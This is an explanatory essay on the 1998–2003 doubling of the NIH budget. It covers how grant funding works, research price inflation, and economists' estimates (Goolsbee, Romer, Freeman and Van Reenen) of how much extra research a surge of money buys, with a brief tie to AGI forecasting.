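# The NIH budget doubling of 1998 to 2003 and the returns to sudden surges in research funding

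## How NIH money becomes research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main agency for medical research. Between 1998 and 2003 Congress doubled its budget, from about $14 billion to $27 billion a year, and then held it nearly flat. Economists have studied the episode to learn by what percentage research increases when spending rises by one percent, both within a few years and over decades. The answer also matters for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Some of those forecasts measure effort in years of researchers' work, so forecasters have to decide how much a sudden influx of people contributes.

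Money that Congress appropriates for NIH passes through a review panel, a university and a laboratory before it funds an experiment, and it can lose some of its value at each stage.

### From appropriation to grant

NIH consists of 27 institutes and centres, 24 of which fund research on particular diseases, areas of health or parts of biology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2025), nearly 82 percent of the 2023 budget went outside the agency, supporting more than 300,000 people at over 2,500 universities, hospitals and other institutions. About 11 percent paid for nearly 6,000 of NIH's own scientists. The total budget is now $47.5 billion, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026).

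Congress funds NIH through an annual appropriation, which sets a sum for each institute and mostly leaves the choice of projects to the institutes. NIH must then commit most of the money to specific grants before the fiscal year ends in September, so it cannot save a sudden increase and wait for better proposals. In *Doubling Down*, an essay on whether to double the budget again, Sampat (2023) recalls that this deadline put NIH under pressure to award money quickly during the first doubling.

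The standard grant is the R01, which supports one investigator and their laboratory, usually for four or five years. Scientists mostly choose the topic themselves and write a proposal. *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes two rounds of review. First, a panel mainly of scientists from outside government rates the proposal on its merits. The institute's advisory council then weighs that rating against the institute's priorities, and the institute's director decides whether to fund it. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, liken this system to a decentralised market, in which researchers use their knowledge of their own field to pick the most promising line of work. NIH is the one very large buyer in this market. They write that an R01 is critical to the careers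 of most academic bioscientists.

NIH has traditionally paid out a multiyear grant, such as a four-year R01, one year at a time. Each further instalment depends on satisfactory progress and on the next appropriation. Scientists do not compete again for these instalments, which are officially called noncompeting renewals. NIH has no legal duty to pay them, but in practice it has renewed most grants for their full term. It therefore pays for grants from earlier years first, and only the remainder of the budget can go to new awards, the grants that scientists win in competition that year. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), new awards make up 15,680 of the roughly 56,600 grants that NIH issued in fiscal year 2026, a little over a quarter.

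During the doubling, NIH normally paid grants in yearly instalments, which make the number of new awards far more volatile than the budget. An imaginary agency with $400 million a year might give four-year grants of $1 million a year each. In a steady state, it would spend $300 million on grants from the previous three years and have $100 million left for 100 new ones. If its budget rose by 5 percent, the extra $20 million would all go to new awards and increase their number by 20 percent, while a 5 percent cut would reduce it by 20 percent. If the agency instead paid each grant in full at the start, it would have no earlier commitments to cover, but each new award would use four years of money at once. NIH has moved partly toward up-front funding since 2025. The AAMC estimates that the share of newly won project grants funded in full up front rose from 10 percent in fiscal 2024 to 25 percent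 in 2025, then fell to 22 percent in 2026.

An applicant's chances depend on how many others apply. NIH (2023) defines the success rate as the percentage of reviewed applications that receive funding in a fiscal year. The reviewed applications include those that reviewers thought too weak to score, and a project submitted twice in one year counts once. If NIH reviews 50,000 applications and funds 10,000, the success rate is 20 percent. If applications then rise to 62,500 and NIH still funds 10,000, the rate falls to 16 percent, even though the agency supports as much research as before.

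Berg (2026), in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, compared three decades of NIH budgets and success rates and found that they moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.69. Applications had grown faster than the money. When Berg divided the inflation-corrected budget by the number of applications, the correlation with the success rate became +0.89. A falling success rate, like the one that followed the doubling, is therefore good evidence that competition has increased, but it doesn't reliably show how much research is going on.

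### Who does the work

The principal investigator, typically a professor, holds the grant and runs the laboratory. Postdocs and graduate students do most of the hands-on work. A postdoc is a researcher with a doctorate who holds a temporary post in someone else's laboratory. Freeman and Van Reenen report that by 1999 the life sciences had 0.77 postdocs for every tenured professor, up from 0.54 in 1987. Scientists usually stop being postdocs by winning a first R01, which lets them run their own laboratory. Winning a second R01 to continue the work is often an unwritten condition of tenure.

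Many of the salaries in such a laboratory are "soft money", which lasts only as long as the grant. Junior staff are therefore the easiest to add. A professor with a new grant can hire a postdoc within months, whereas a new principal investigator needs a faculty post, floor space and years of prior training. Temporary posts are also the easiest to cut when grants become scarce. The university also takes a share of each grant for buildings and administration. These indirect costs came to $9.3 billion of the $33 billion that NIH awarded in fiscal 2024, or 28 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service.

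One way to measure research activity is to count researcher-years. A researcher-year is one researcher working full time for one year, so a laboratory with three postdocs, two graduate students and a professor who spends half her time on research contributes 5.5 researcher-years annually. The unit is convenient but crude, because it counts a student in her first month the same as a postdoc in his fifth year, and two laboratories racing to the same result as twice the work of one. Effective effort means researcher-years corrected for inexperience, duplication and crowding. Payroll records don't show effective effort, so much of the argument about research surges is over how large the correction should be.

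### Dollars and what they buy

Comparing budgets across years requires adjusting for inflation. Nominal dollars are the amounts in the budget, and real dollars are those amounts after the adjustment, which depends on the price index used. The Consumer Price Index (CPI) measures the prices of what households buy. The Biomedical Research and Development Price Index (BRDPI) measures the prices of what NIH pays for, mainly researchers' salaries but also supplies, equipment and other items, each weighted by its share of NIH spending. The annual change in the BRDPI approximates how much the NIH budget would have to grow to fund the same research.

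*National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021*, Lauer's analysis of more than 800,000 awards, separates price increases from changes in what NIH chooses to buy. In his example, a car-rental firm that bought ten mid-size sedans last year buys ten luxury sedans this year, so it spends more, but not because of inflation. Similarly, NIH spends more per grant when it shifts toward large clinical trials, and neither price index should count that as a price increase.

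The choice of index matters for the doubling because research prices rose faster than general prices in every year from 1998 to 2012. The NIH budget grew 99 percent in nominal terms, from $13.675 billion in 1998 to $27.167 billion in 2003, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*. Freeman and Van Reenen put the real increase at 76 percent by the CPI and 66 percent by the BRDPI. Salaries carry the most weight in the BRDPI, so if a surge of money bids up scientists' pay, the index rises and the surge looks smaller. An economist who wants to know what the extra dollars bought has to treat that pay rise as part of the result, but deflating by the BRDPI removes it.

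### Elasticity, in the short run and the long run

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one percent change in another. If a budget grows by 10 percent and the number of published papers grows by 4 percent in response, the elasticity of papers to dollars is 0.4. An elasticity of 1 means that research output grows in proportion to the budget. Below 1, the extra dollars produce less research per dollar than the earlier ones did.

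For changes as large as a doubling the percentages compound, and the rule becomes

new output ÷ old output = (new spending ÷ old spending)^elasticity

With an elasticity of 0.4, twice the money gives 2^0.4, or about 1.32 times the output: a gain of 32 percent.

The same field can have two quite different elasticities depending on how long one waits. In the short run the number of trained researchers and equipped laboratories is close to fixed. The long run begins once both have had time to adjust. Freeman and Van Reenen describe the adjustment with a formula that economists use for machinery:

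Kₜ = Iₜ + (1 − δ)Kₜ₋₁

Here K is the number of scientists doing research in year t, I is the number of newly trained scientists who enter, and δ is the fraction who leave each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 100,000 scientists, and that each year 3 percent leave and 3,000 newcomers replace them. If the field doubles its intake to 6,000 a year and keeps it there, it will have 103,000 scientists after one year, about 114,000 after five years, the length of the NIH doubling, and about 146,000 after twenty. The total will eventually approach 200,000, but it will take about 23 years to get halfway there, to 150,000.

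Real fields can add people more quickly, because scientists can move into research from teaching or industry, or immigrate. Freeman and Van Reenen think that biomedical money draws more scientists from abroad than it once did. When too few people come from these sources, the extra money raises the pay of scientists already in the field. Higher pay should eventually attract more people, so the long-run elasticity should exceed the short-run one, but the size of the difference has to be measured.

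### The chain from dollars to results

The elasticity of research output to dollars is the product of three others:

elasticity of output to dollars = (real inputs to dollars) × (effective researchers to real inputs) × (output to effective researchers)

Real inputs are the people, equipment and materials that the money pays for, and they grow more slowly than spending when wages and prices rise. The number of effective researchers grows more slowly than real inputs when the new staff are novices, when laboratories duplicate each other's work, or when more of the money goes to buildings. Output can grow more slowly still, because an agency that has already funded its best proposals must fund weaker ones, and because some experiments take a fixed amount of time.

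Losses that look tolerable at each link can lead to a poor return, because their effects multiply. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | After a few years | After decades |
|---|---|---|
| Real inputs to dollars | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Effective researchers to real inputs | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Output to effective researchers | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Output to dollars (product) | 0.39 | 0.63 |
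| Extra output from twice the dollars | 31% | 55% |

Every link in the short-run column is at least 0.7, yet doubling the money increases research by less than a third. In the long-run column, prices have settled and the novices have gained experience, so most of the loss in the upper two links is gone. The link from effective researchers to output stays at 0.7 because, in this example, the marginal project does not improve with time.

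The chain also helps avoid comparing unlike estimates, since studies that start at different points in it could report different elasticities and all be correct. A study that relates papers to nominal dollars covers the whole chain. One that starts from BRDPI-adjusted dollars leaves out most of the loss to rising prices. A forecast in researcher-years starts later still, after the researchers have been hired.

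### The doubling as an experiment

The doubling is well suited to estimating these quantities. The increase was large and fast, at 14 to 17 percent a year for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service. It went to one field through one agency that keeps detailed records, and then it stopped, so economists can study how the same system responded to both the surge and the slowdown. But they cannot observe what would have happened if the NIH budget had kept growing at its old pace after 1998. Companies and private foundations were also funding research in those years, and the number of papers would have changed in any case. Freeman and Van Reenen find little clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output, but they concede that without a well-specified account of what would otherwise have happened, they cannot rule out that it produced more and better science. Comparing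 scientists who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one solves part of this problem, but it measures only the effect of one grant on one career. It misses the surge's effect on the market for postdocs, because both groups were hiring from the same pool at the same wages.

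## Before 1998: the campaign to double the budget and the economists' warning

The campaign to double the NIH budget followed several years in which scientists found grants harder to win. Between 1987 and 1993, the share of applications for R01s and similar grants that NIH funded fell from 42.5 to 27.4 percent for scientists who had held NIH grants before, and from 23.4 to 15.6 percent for first-time applicants, according to figures that Freeman and Van Reenen reproduce. The budget was growing at the time, from $7.89 billion in 1989 to $11.34 billion in fiscal 1995, according to Spector's *Whither Harkin-Hatfield?*. But previously funded scientists submitted 21 percent more applications in 1993 than in 1987, and NIH gave them 22 percent fewer awards.

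In 1993 the biologists J. Michael Bishop, Marc Kirschner and Harold Varmus made the case for a doubling in an editorial in the journal *Science*. As Sampat recalls, they thought NIH scientists need not concern themselves with practical applications because drug and biotechnology companies had shown they could develop the results of basic research. Varmus later became director of NIH and held the post when the doubling began.

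Before Congress doubled the NIH budget, it came close to cutting it. Senators Tom Harkin and Mark Hatfield had tried in 1994 to secure more research money through the health-care reform bills, which Congress shelved. Republicans then won the House, and its budget committee told John Porter, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NIH, to cut the agency's budget by 5 percent a year for five years. "I thought it was insane," Porter recalls in The Scientist's *John Porter*. He gathered Nobel laureates, heads of drug companies and research advocates to persuade the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, to raise the budget instead. In the Senate, an amendment by Hatfield blocked a 10 percent cut in 1995, according to Research!America, a group that lobbies for medical research.

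By 1998, before any of the doubling money had arrived, success rates were back up to 35.0 percent for previously funded scientists and 22.7 percent for first-time applicants. The shortage that had set off the campaign had eased considerably by the time it succeeded.

People outside science had long campaigned for medical research. Sampat describes in *Taking Stock* how Mary Lasker and Florence Mahoney turned to research funding after they failed to win national health insurance. The NIH budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $959 million in 1965. Cook-Deegan (2023) points out that physics, mathematics and engineering had no comparable following, because few voters feel about them as they do about cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

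In the 1990s, disease groups competed with one another for NIH money. Gonsalves (2014) remembers advocates for heart disease and Parkinson's disease citing the number of patients with each illness to argue that NIH should shift money away from HIV/AIDS. The actor Christopher Reeve urged the groups to work together for a larger total budget. Doubling the whole budget suited such an alliance because one group could gain money without another losing it.

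Research!America ran opinion polls and public-awareness campaigns, and publicised the finding that only three cents of every dollar spent on health care went to research. Sampat reports that advocates placed poll-tested messages in opinion pieces across the country and recruited leading scientists to help make the case. They said research would reduce the economic losses from disease and help the life-science industry grow.

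### Five years or ten

A budget must grow 14.9 percent a year to double in five years, or 7.2 percent a year to double in ten. Congress had proposals for both timetables from the start. On 21 January 1997 Senator Connie Mack, a Florida Republican who had survived cancer, introduced a resolution calling for NIH appropriations to double over five fiscal years. On the same day Senator Phil Gramm of Texas introduced a bill to double all civilian federal research over ten years, from $32.5 billion to $65 billion, as the American Institute of Physics reported in *Sen. Gramm Proposed Doubling Federal Research Dollars by 2007* (1997). Each senator cosponsored the other's measure.

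In October, Gramm introduced a new bill that kept the ten-year timetable and had two Democratic cosponsors, Joseph Lieberman and Jeff Bingaman. The American Physical Society (APS) endorsed it, having already joined 106 other scientific societies in calling for federal research spending to double by 2009.

Documents from the time suggest that the coalition in Congress wanted to double the NIH budget in five years and that the Clinton administration favoured a slower pace. Freeman and Van Reenen write instead that the coalition favoured ten years and the administration chose five. Mack's resolution of January 1997 already had the five-year goal, and President Clinton's budget request of February 1998 was much closer to the ten-year pace. Smaglik reports in *Lobbyists Urge Scientists To Get Involved on the Hill* that NIH had $13.648 billion for 1998 and that the Senate appropriations committee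 proposed $15.6 billion for the following year, an increase of 14 percent. The proposal was $819 million above Clinton's request, which therefore amounted to a rise of about 8 percent. Congress settled on an increase of about $2 billion, roughly what the five-year goal required.

Mack argued for the money by pointing to disease and the prospect of cures. In the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 15* (1997), he and his cosponsors list death rates from cancer and heart disease, then treatments that NIH research had helped produce. In his speech, Mack asked colleagues to consider how much the country had saved by conquering polio. He did not explain why the increase should take five years, whether laboratories could absorb it that quickly, or what should happen in the sixth year. No formal comparison of faster and slower increases appears to have informed the decision.

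Once the increases had started, they gained support in both parties. In February 2000, thirteen Republican and Democratic senators sponsored a resolution for another $2.7 billion. George W. Bush backed the doubling in his presidential campaign, and by December 2000 the budget had reached $20.3 billion, according to Hollon's *NIH Budget Maintains Doubling Momentum*.

### Goolsbee's argument about pay

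In May 1998, as Congress was considering the first large increase, the economist Austan Goolsbee published a short paper on what government research money buys. Most research spending is pay for scientists and engineers, about three-quarters of it according to Freeman and Salzman in *Engineering in a Global Economy*. Since the number of trained scientists is nearly fixed in the short run, part of any sudden increase in spending just pays the same people more for their time.

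To measure the effect, Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared the wages of scientists and engineers with changes in federal research spending between 1968 and 1994. The wages came from the Current Population Survey, a large household survey that the US government uses to track employment. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, explains that direct federal spending is a good test because it avoids a problem with subsidies. When the government subsidises a company's research, the company may cut its own spending, so economists have to work out how much demand has actually risen.

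Goolsbee found large effects on pay. Between 1980 and 1984, during the defence build-up under President Reagan, federal research spending rose by 11 percent as a share of national income. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent. Postrel (1999) reports in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This makes it less likely that a general rise in engineers' pay explains the result. But federal research spending had only a few large swings in those 26 years, so the estimates depend heavily on what else was happening to defence specialists during each one.

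Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high because they treat all the extra spending as extra research. The true effect would then be 67 to 77 percent of the conventional estimate. Postrel's summary, that most of the money went into higher salaries, is stronger than this correction implies.

The higher pay moves money from taxpayers to scientists, so it isn't waste in the way that an unused laboratory is. But a government that wants more research this year gets less than it would expect from the amount it spends.

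### How many researchers a doubling buys

The argument can be turned into a general rule. Romer starts from an identity:

E = N × w

E is spending on research, N is the number of researchers and w is their average pay. For simplicity, suppose that pay is the only cost. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the elasticity of labour supply, meaning the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by one percent. N is then proportional to w^η, or equivalently, w is proportional to N^(1/η). Substituting this into the identity makes spending proportional to N × N^(1/η), which is N^((1+η)/η). Solving for N gives

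N is proportional to E^(η/(1+η))

The elasticity of the number of researchers with respect to spending is therefore η/(1+η), and the elasticity of pay is 1/(1+η). The two add up to 1 because every extra dollar goes either to more people or to higher pay.

| Supply elasticity η | Elasticity of headcount to spending | Extra researchers when spending doubles | Rise in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
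| 0.5 | 0.33 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 59% | 26% |

Even with η at 2, meaning a 10 percent pay rise brings in about 20 percent more researchers, doubling the money falls well short of doubling the workforce. It would double only if employers could hire any number of people at the going wage.

Applying the same rule to Goolsbee's results for the defence build-up gives a rough check. If spending on physicists rose by the same 11 percent as federal research, and their pay rose by 6.2 percent, the remaining 4.8 percent or so went to employing more of them. That implies an η of about 0.8. The same calculation for aeronautical engineers gives 1.2. Both numbers are uncertain because spending on these two groups probably didn't rise by exactly 11 percent. Defence money may have raised it faster, while private employers, who also hire physicists and engineers, may have slowed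 its growth.

Two features of real research budgets change the result. First, laboratories also buy equipment and supplies, whose makers can often expand production without raising prices much. If pay stays at three-quarters of spending and other prices don't change, then with an η of 0.5 the elasticity of real inputs to dollars is 0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.5. Doubling the budget would then raise inputs by 41 percent instead of 26 percent. Romer accepts that grants can increase the use of equipment, but thinks a government with that aim should subsidise the equipment directly. Equipment made up only 5 to 7 percent of university research spending in the 1990s.

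The other is that NIH is not the only employer of biologists. Suppose a field has a fixed supply of 100,000 researchers, half paid by NIH and half by companies. If NIH doubles its spending and the companies keep theirs the same, total spending rises by half, and so does pay. NIH can now employ about 66,700 researchers, a third more than before, but the companies can afford only 33,300. Someone who counted only the people on NIH grants would see a large increase, even though the total number of researchers had not changed.

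This is the crowding out that Goolsbee describes. When defence contracts bid up the pay of electrical engineers, a computer manufacturer with no federal money has to pay more for its own engineers and can afford less research. *Defensive Hiring*, a later paper about private employers, describes established firms exploiting the same scarcity by recruiting researchers partly to raise potential rivals' wage bills, a tactic that could also affect the pay of AI researchers.

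Supporters of federal research funding see the opposite effect on industry. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) argues that public research draws in private money because companies build on its discoveries. Both effects can occur, though usually at different times. A company pays higher wages as soon as NIH starts hiring, but it can't use a discovery until someone has made it. In a five-year surge, the cost to industry is therefore likely to come before much of the benefit.

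### Romer and the supply of scientists

Paul Romer, an economist then at Stanford, asked why the supply of scientists responds so weakly to demand. He was mainly interested in research by companies. Raising US research spending by one percent of national income, about $100 billion a year at the time, would require about 500,000 more research workers if each cost $200,000 to employ and equip. Romer wanted policymakers to explain where these people would come from. He argued that for two decades the federal government had tried to encourage innovation by subsidising demand, through a tax credit for company research and grants to businesses, and had ignored the universities that train scientists.

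He thought universities had reasons to keep the number of science students down. A liberal arts university with many professors in other subjects can't easily move posts to physics or engineering when more students want to study those subjects. Science departments can limit their teaching by grading strictly, and other departments can attract students by grading generously. At 21 selective universities, 54 percent of students in second-level mathematics courses received an A or a B, compared with 85 percent in English. Among white students nationally, 12 percent entered university intending to major in natural science and 9 percent in engineering, but only 8 percent and 5 percent of graduates took degrees in those subjects.

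Students also knew little about the pay they could expect. Romer had a research assistant request application materials from 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering. None provided the distribution of their graduates' salaries, even after a second request. Seven of ten business schools included salary information in their first reply. A rise in scientists' pay can't draw students into science if they don't know about it.

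Romer proposed subsidising the supply of scientists and engineers. The government would pay universities about $10,000 for each additional science or engineering degree they awarded. He estimated that $1 billion a year could add 100,000 graduates to the roughly 200,000 already taking such degrees each year. National examinations would discourage universities from relabelling other degrees as science or lowering their standards to collect the money. Promising students would receive fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study and could use them in any natural science or engineering programme.

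These measures would increase the number of researchers available at every level of pay, so the same budget would employ more of them. They would have been too slow to help with a surge that had already begun. An undergraduate who chose science in 1998 because of such a programme would have graduated in about 2002, and would then have needed a doctorate to compete for most NIH-funded research posts.

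### Whether biologists are like defence engineers

Goolsbee's strongest evidence comes from physicists and aeronautical engineers, but Romer's own figures point to a surplus of trained biologists in the 1990s. The share of people with life science doctorates who were in postdoctoral posts three or four years after graduating rose from 6 percent in 1973 to 29 percent in 1995. Over the same period, the share without a permanent full-time job in science or engineering five or six years after the doctorate rose from 11 to 39 percent.

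Romer traces the surplus to research funding. Professors with grants need graduate students to do the work, so more research money produces more people with doctorates, whether or not universities create permanent jobs for them. NIH could therefore expand in 1998 by hiring from the many people who had already finished their training and wanted to stay in research. For postdocs, η was probably well above the 0.8 that the defence build-up implies for physicists. It was probably much lower for principal investigators, since universities had to provide a faculty post and a laboratory for each new one. A surge in biology funding was therefore likely to add junior staff quickly without raising their pay much, but to add few independent scientists.

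Immigration also makes the supply of researchers more elastic. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of foreign citizens earning US doctorates in natural science and engineering doubled from about 4,500 a year to 9,000, while the number of US citizens earning them rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. Laboratories could also recruit postdocs trained abroad without waiting for American universities to produce more.

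The remaining reply to Goolsbee is that higher pay attracts new entrants if it lasts long enough. According to Postrel, he accepted that subsidies could encourage more people to become scientists, but thought that raising everyone's salary was a roundabout way to do it. Later evidence suggests students can respond strongly to higher pay. Freeman and Salzman cite petroleum engineering, where companies raised starting pay in the early 2000s after decades of little hiring. The number of graduates began to rise within two to three years, and by 2012 it was five times its level in 2005–06. The field is small and people can enter it with a first degree, so it probably shows how quickly supply can respond in favourable conditions.

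In economists' cobweb model, students choose a field when its pay is high and finish training at about the same time some years later, when there may no longer be enough jobs for them. Freeman applied the model to engineers in 1971. Training took especially long in biology, where by 1997 the median life scientist took eight years to earn a doctorate. A student who entered graduate school in 1998 because of the growing NIH budget would typically have finished in 2006, three years after the doubling ended.

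## 1998 to 2003: what the extra money bought in prices, grants and people

By 2003 Congress was giving NIH $13.5 billion a year more than in 1998, but part of the increase went on higher prices. Freeman and Van Reenen calculate that the budget rose in real terms by 76 percent using the CPI and 66 percent using the BRDPI, which implies that consumer prices rose by about 13 percent over the five years and research prices by about 20 percent. By either measure the budget grew far faster than before. After consumer inflation, it grew by 12 percent a year during the doubling, compared with 3.4 percent a year in the decade to 1997.

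### Research prices

Research prices rose about 6 percent more than consumer prices. If the doubling caused that whole difference by bidding up pay and supplies, the two real growth figures give an estimate of the first link in the chain from dollars to results, the elasticity of real inputs to dollars. For large changes, an elasticity is the logarithm of one growth factor divided by the logarithm of the other:

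ln 1.66 ÷ ln 1.76 = 0.90

A budget increase of 10 percent after consumer inflation would then have bought about 9 percent more people, equipment and materials.

The true loss was probably smaller, because research prices also outpaced consumer prices when the budget was flat. In a book extract on the blog The Finch and Pea, *The state of R01 funding and how we got here*, the economist Paula Stephan reports that the BRDPI rose 29 percent and the CPI 20 percent between 2000 and 2007. The gap was about 1.0 percent a year, compared with 1.2 percent during the doubling. Excluding the doubling years that fall within Stephan's period lowers her gap only to about 0.9 percent a year. On these figures, the surge raised research prices by little more than 1 percent over five years, and each 1 percent increase in funding bought close to 1 percent more real inputs.

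Goolsbee's results for the defence build-up imply a much larger effect. If salaries are three-quarters of research spending and account for the whole 6 percent gap, research pay rose about 8 percent faster than consumer prices. If biologists' pay had responded as Goolsbee estimated for physicists, a 76 percent increase in spending would have raised it by nearly 40 percent. The effect was smaller partly because NIH is not the only employer of biologists, so total spending on them rose by less than 76 percent. Laboratories could also recruit abroad, whereas defence contractors hire only US citizens for their most sensitive research.

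### What a fixed bundle leaves out

The BRDPI may understate how much more expensive research became, because it tracks the price of a fixed bundle of inputs. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the index, reported in its *2008 Biomedical Research and Development Price Index Expenditure Survey* (2008) that its estimates for 2003 still used spending weights from 1993. It conceded that this "weakened the reliability" of the figures and proposed surveying 150 institutions every year to keep the weights up to date. The old weights would have made the BRDPI understate inflation if laboratories had shifted their spending toward inputs whose prices were rising quickly, or overstate it if they had shifted toward cheaper substitutes.

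Even with perfect weights, a price index does not measure the cost of employing a researcher. Suppose a laboratory employs four researchers, each costing $50,000 a year in pay and $25,000 in supplies, so its budget is $300,000. Five years later, all prices are 20 percent higher and each researcher uses twice as many supplies. Each now costs $60,000 in pay and $60,000 in supplies, which brings the budget to $480,000. The price index correctly rises by 20 percent, and the laboratory's real budget has grown by a third. But it still employs four researchers, and each costs 60 percent more. The extra supplies may make them more productive, but any such gain should be counted later, as more output per researcher.

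A price index also doesn't measure changes in who pays. If a grant that covered a quarter of a professor's $100,000 salary now covers half, NIH pays $25,000 more, even though no price has changed and she works the same hours. BRDPI-adjusted spending rises, but research increases only if her university puts the $25,000 it saves into research. Stephan writes that this kind of shift occurred, as more faculty moved into soft-money positions and charged a larger share of their salaries to grants.

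### More grants, and larger ones

NIH can spend a larger budget on a greater number of grants or on larger ones. Between 1997 and 2003 it did both. The number of R01s it awarded for new projects rose from 3,476 to 4,526 a year, or 30 percent, and their average value rose from $217,348 to $345,426, or 59 percent. Since total spending is the number of grants multiplied by their average size, logarithms turn the growth into a sum:

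ln(growth in total) = ln(growth in number) + ln(growth in size)

0.727 = 0.264 + 0.463

The increase in the number of awards therefore accounts for 36 percent of the growth in spending on new R01 projects, and the increase in their size accounts for 64 percent. The number of continuation grants, which scientists compete for to extend existing projects, rose from 2,624 to 2,858, while their average value rose from $261,662 to $357,103. By the same method, number accounts for 22 percent of the growth in spending on these grants and size for 78 percent.

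These calculations use nominal dollars, so they count inflation as growth in grant size. Research prices rose by more than 20 percent between 1997 and 2003. In real terms, the average new R01 grew by about 30 percent, almost exactly as much as the number of grants did.

About two-thirds of the real growth in funding for research project grants, the broader class that includes R01s, came from an increase in the number of grants. The share is about the same in two sources that count grants differently. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compares NIH's newly won grants in 2003 with the average for 1995 to 1998, while Lauer counts every grant that NIH was paying in a given year, including those from earlier competitions.

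| Grants | Dollars | Growth in number | Growth in average size | Share of growth due to number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New R01 projects, 1997 to 2003 | Nominal | 30% | 59% | 36% |
| R01 continuations, 1997 to 2003 | Nominal | 9% | 36% | 22% |
| Newly won project grants, 1995–98 to 2003 | Real | 47% | 23% | 65% |
| All project grants in payment, 1998 to 2003 | Real | 32% | 15% | 66% |

The number of new awards rose unevenly as the budget grew. NIH awarded 6,327 R01s and equivalent grants in 1998 and 7,111 in 1999, an increase of 12 percent. The number then fell gradually to 6,834 in 2002, although the budget was still growing by about 15 percent a year, and rose sharply to 7,450 in 2003.

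Yearly instalments can produce this pattern. Suppose the imaginary agency described earlier, which makes 100 new four-year awards a year from a budget of $400 million, gets 15 percent more each year for five years. Its new awards rise from 100 to 160, then to 169, 179, 191 and, in the fifth year, 265. Growth slows after the first jump because the agency has to keep paying for the larger groups of grants it has already awarded. In the fifth year, the first of those groups ends, which frees money for new awards. The number of NIH awards followed a similar course with smaller jumps, as one would expect, since NIH was also making its grants larger and expanding other programmes.

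The total number of research grants the NIH was paying rose from 33,703 in 1998 to 46,081 in 2003, an increase of between 2,200 and 2,900 each year. But a scientist looking for a first grant would have noticed little change after 1999.

Most of the additional awards went to scientists whom NIH had funded before. NIH made 1,123 more awards of R01s and equivalents in 2003 than in 1998, and 948 of them went to previously funded applicants. First-time awards rose by 11 percent, from 1,545 to 1,720. According to Stephan, the share of investigators with more than one R01 rose from 22 to 29 percent. If each of these investigators held two, the average rose from 1.22 R01s per investigator to 1.29, so the number of grants could grow by nearly 6 percent without any new laboratories.

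### Why grants grew

Stephan gives several reasons why the average R01 became more expensive. Universities moved salaries onto grants and raised the tuition that grants pay for graduate students, which let them collect more federal money. Equipment and supplies also became more expensive.

NIH also changed the mix of grants it funded. According to Lauer, the share of project grants for studies of people but not animals rose from 26 to 30 percent between 1998 and 2003. The number of cooperative agreements, in which NIH staff take a substantial part in the project, grew from 623 to 1,493, and the number of grants costing over $5 million a year in 2021 prices grew from 38 to 102. Awards of two types for small or exploratory projects also increased, from 1,424 to 3,920, which held down the average cost of a grant. After adjusting for such differences among grants, Lauer found no remaining upward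 trend in real costs from 1998 to 2021.

Grants also grew at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports over half of federally funded non-medical basic research at universities, although its budget rose much less than that of NIH. The average NSF award rose by 72 percent between 1997 and 2006, from $78,223 to $134,595 a year, while the number of awards rose by 13 percent. NSF deliberately made its awards larger after White House budget officials complained in 2001 that researchers spent too much time writing proposals. Its average award grew by 6.2 percent a year over the whole period, compared with 8.0 percent for new R01 projects between 1997 and 2003. NIH grants would therefore probably have grown without the doubling, though perhaps not as quickly.

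Whether a larger grant is a worse use of money depends on what it pays for. A second postdoc adds about as many researcher-years as a new grant to another laboratory would, and can add them sooner because the laboratory already exists. A sequencing machine adds none directly but may speed up everyone's work. The part that most clearly adds nothing is salary that the university previously paid, and NIH's records of award sizes don't separate it from the rest.

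### Buildings and debt

Universities spent their own money in response to the doubling. According to Stephan, some saw a chance to join a higher "league" of research institutions. They drew on donations, state and local funds, and borrowing to expand, and they hired faculty and research scientists, many of whom had to fund their salaries from grants. *Sustaining the Engine of U.S. Biomedical Discovery* (Heinig, Krakower and colleagues, 2007) reports the same expansion at academic medical centres, where most NIH-sponsored research takes place.

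Buildings took longer than hiring. Medical schools began planning their expansion during the doubling, but most started construction only after 2003, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Med schools are building but the wells run dry* (2007). Koizumi, an analyst at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told the newspaper that universities were borrowing to pay for many of the projects and then had to fill the space with funded researchers. Because of the delay, the new buildings had not yet begun to take a larger share of each grant when the doubling ended. By Lauer's figures, indirect costs, which cover buildings and administration, were about 32 percent of the average project grant in 1998 and 31 percent in 2003.

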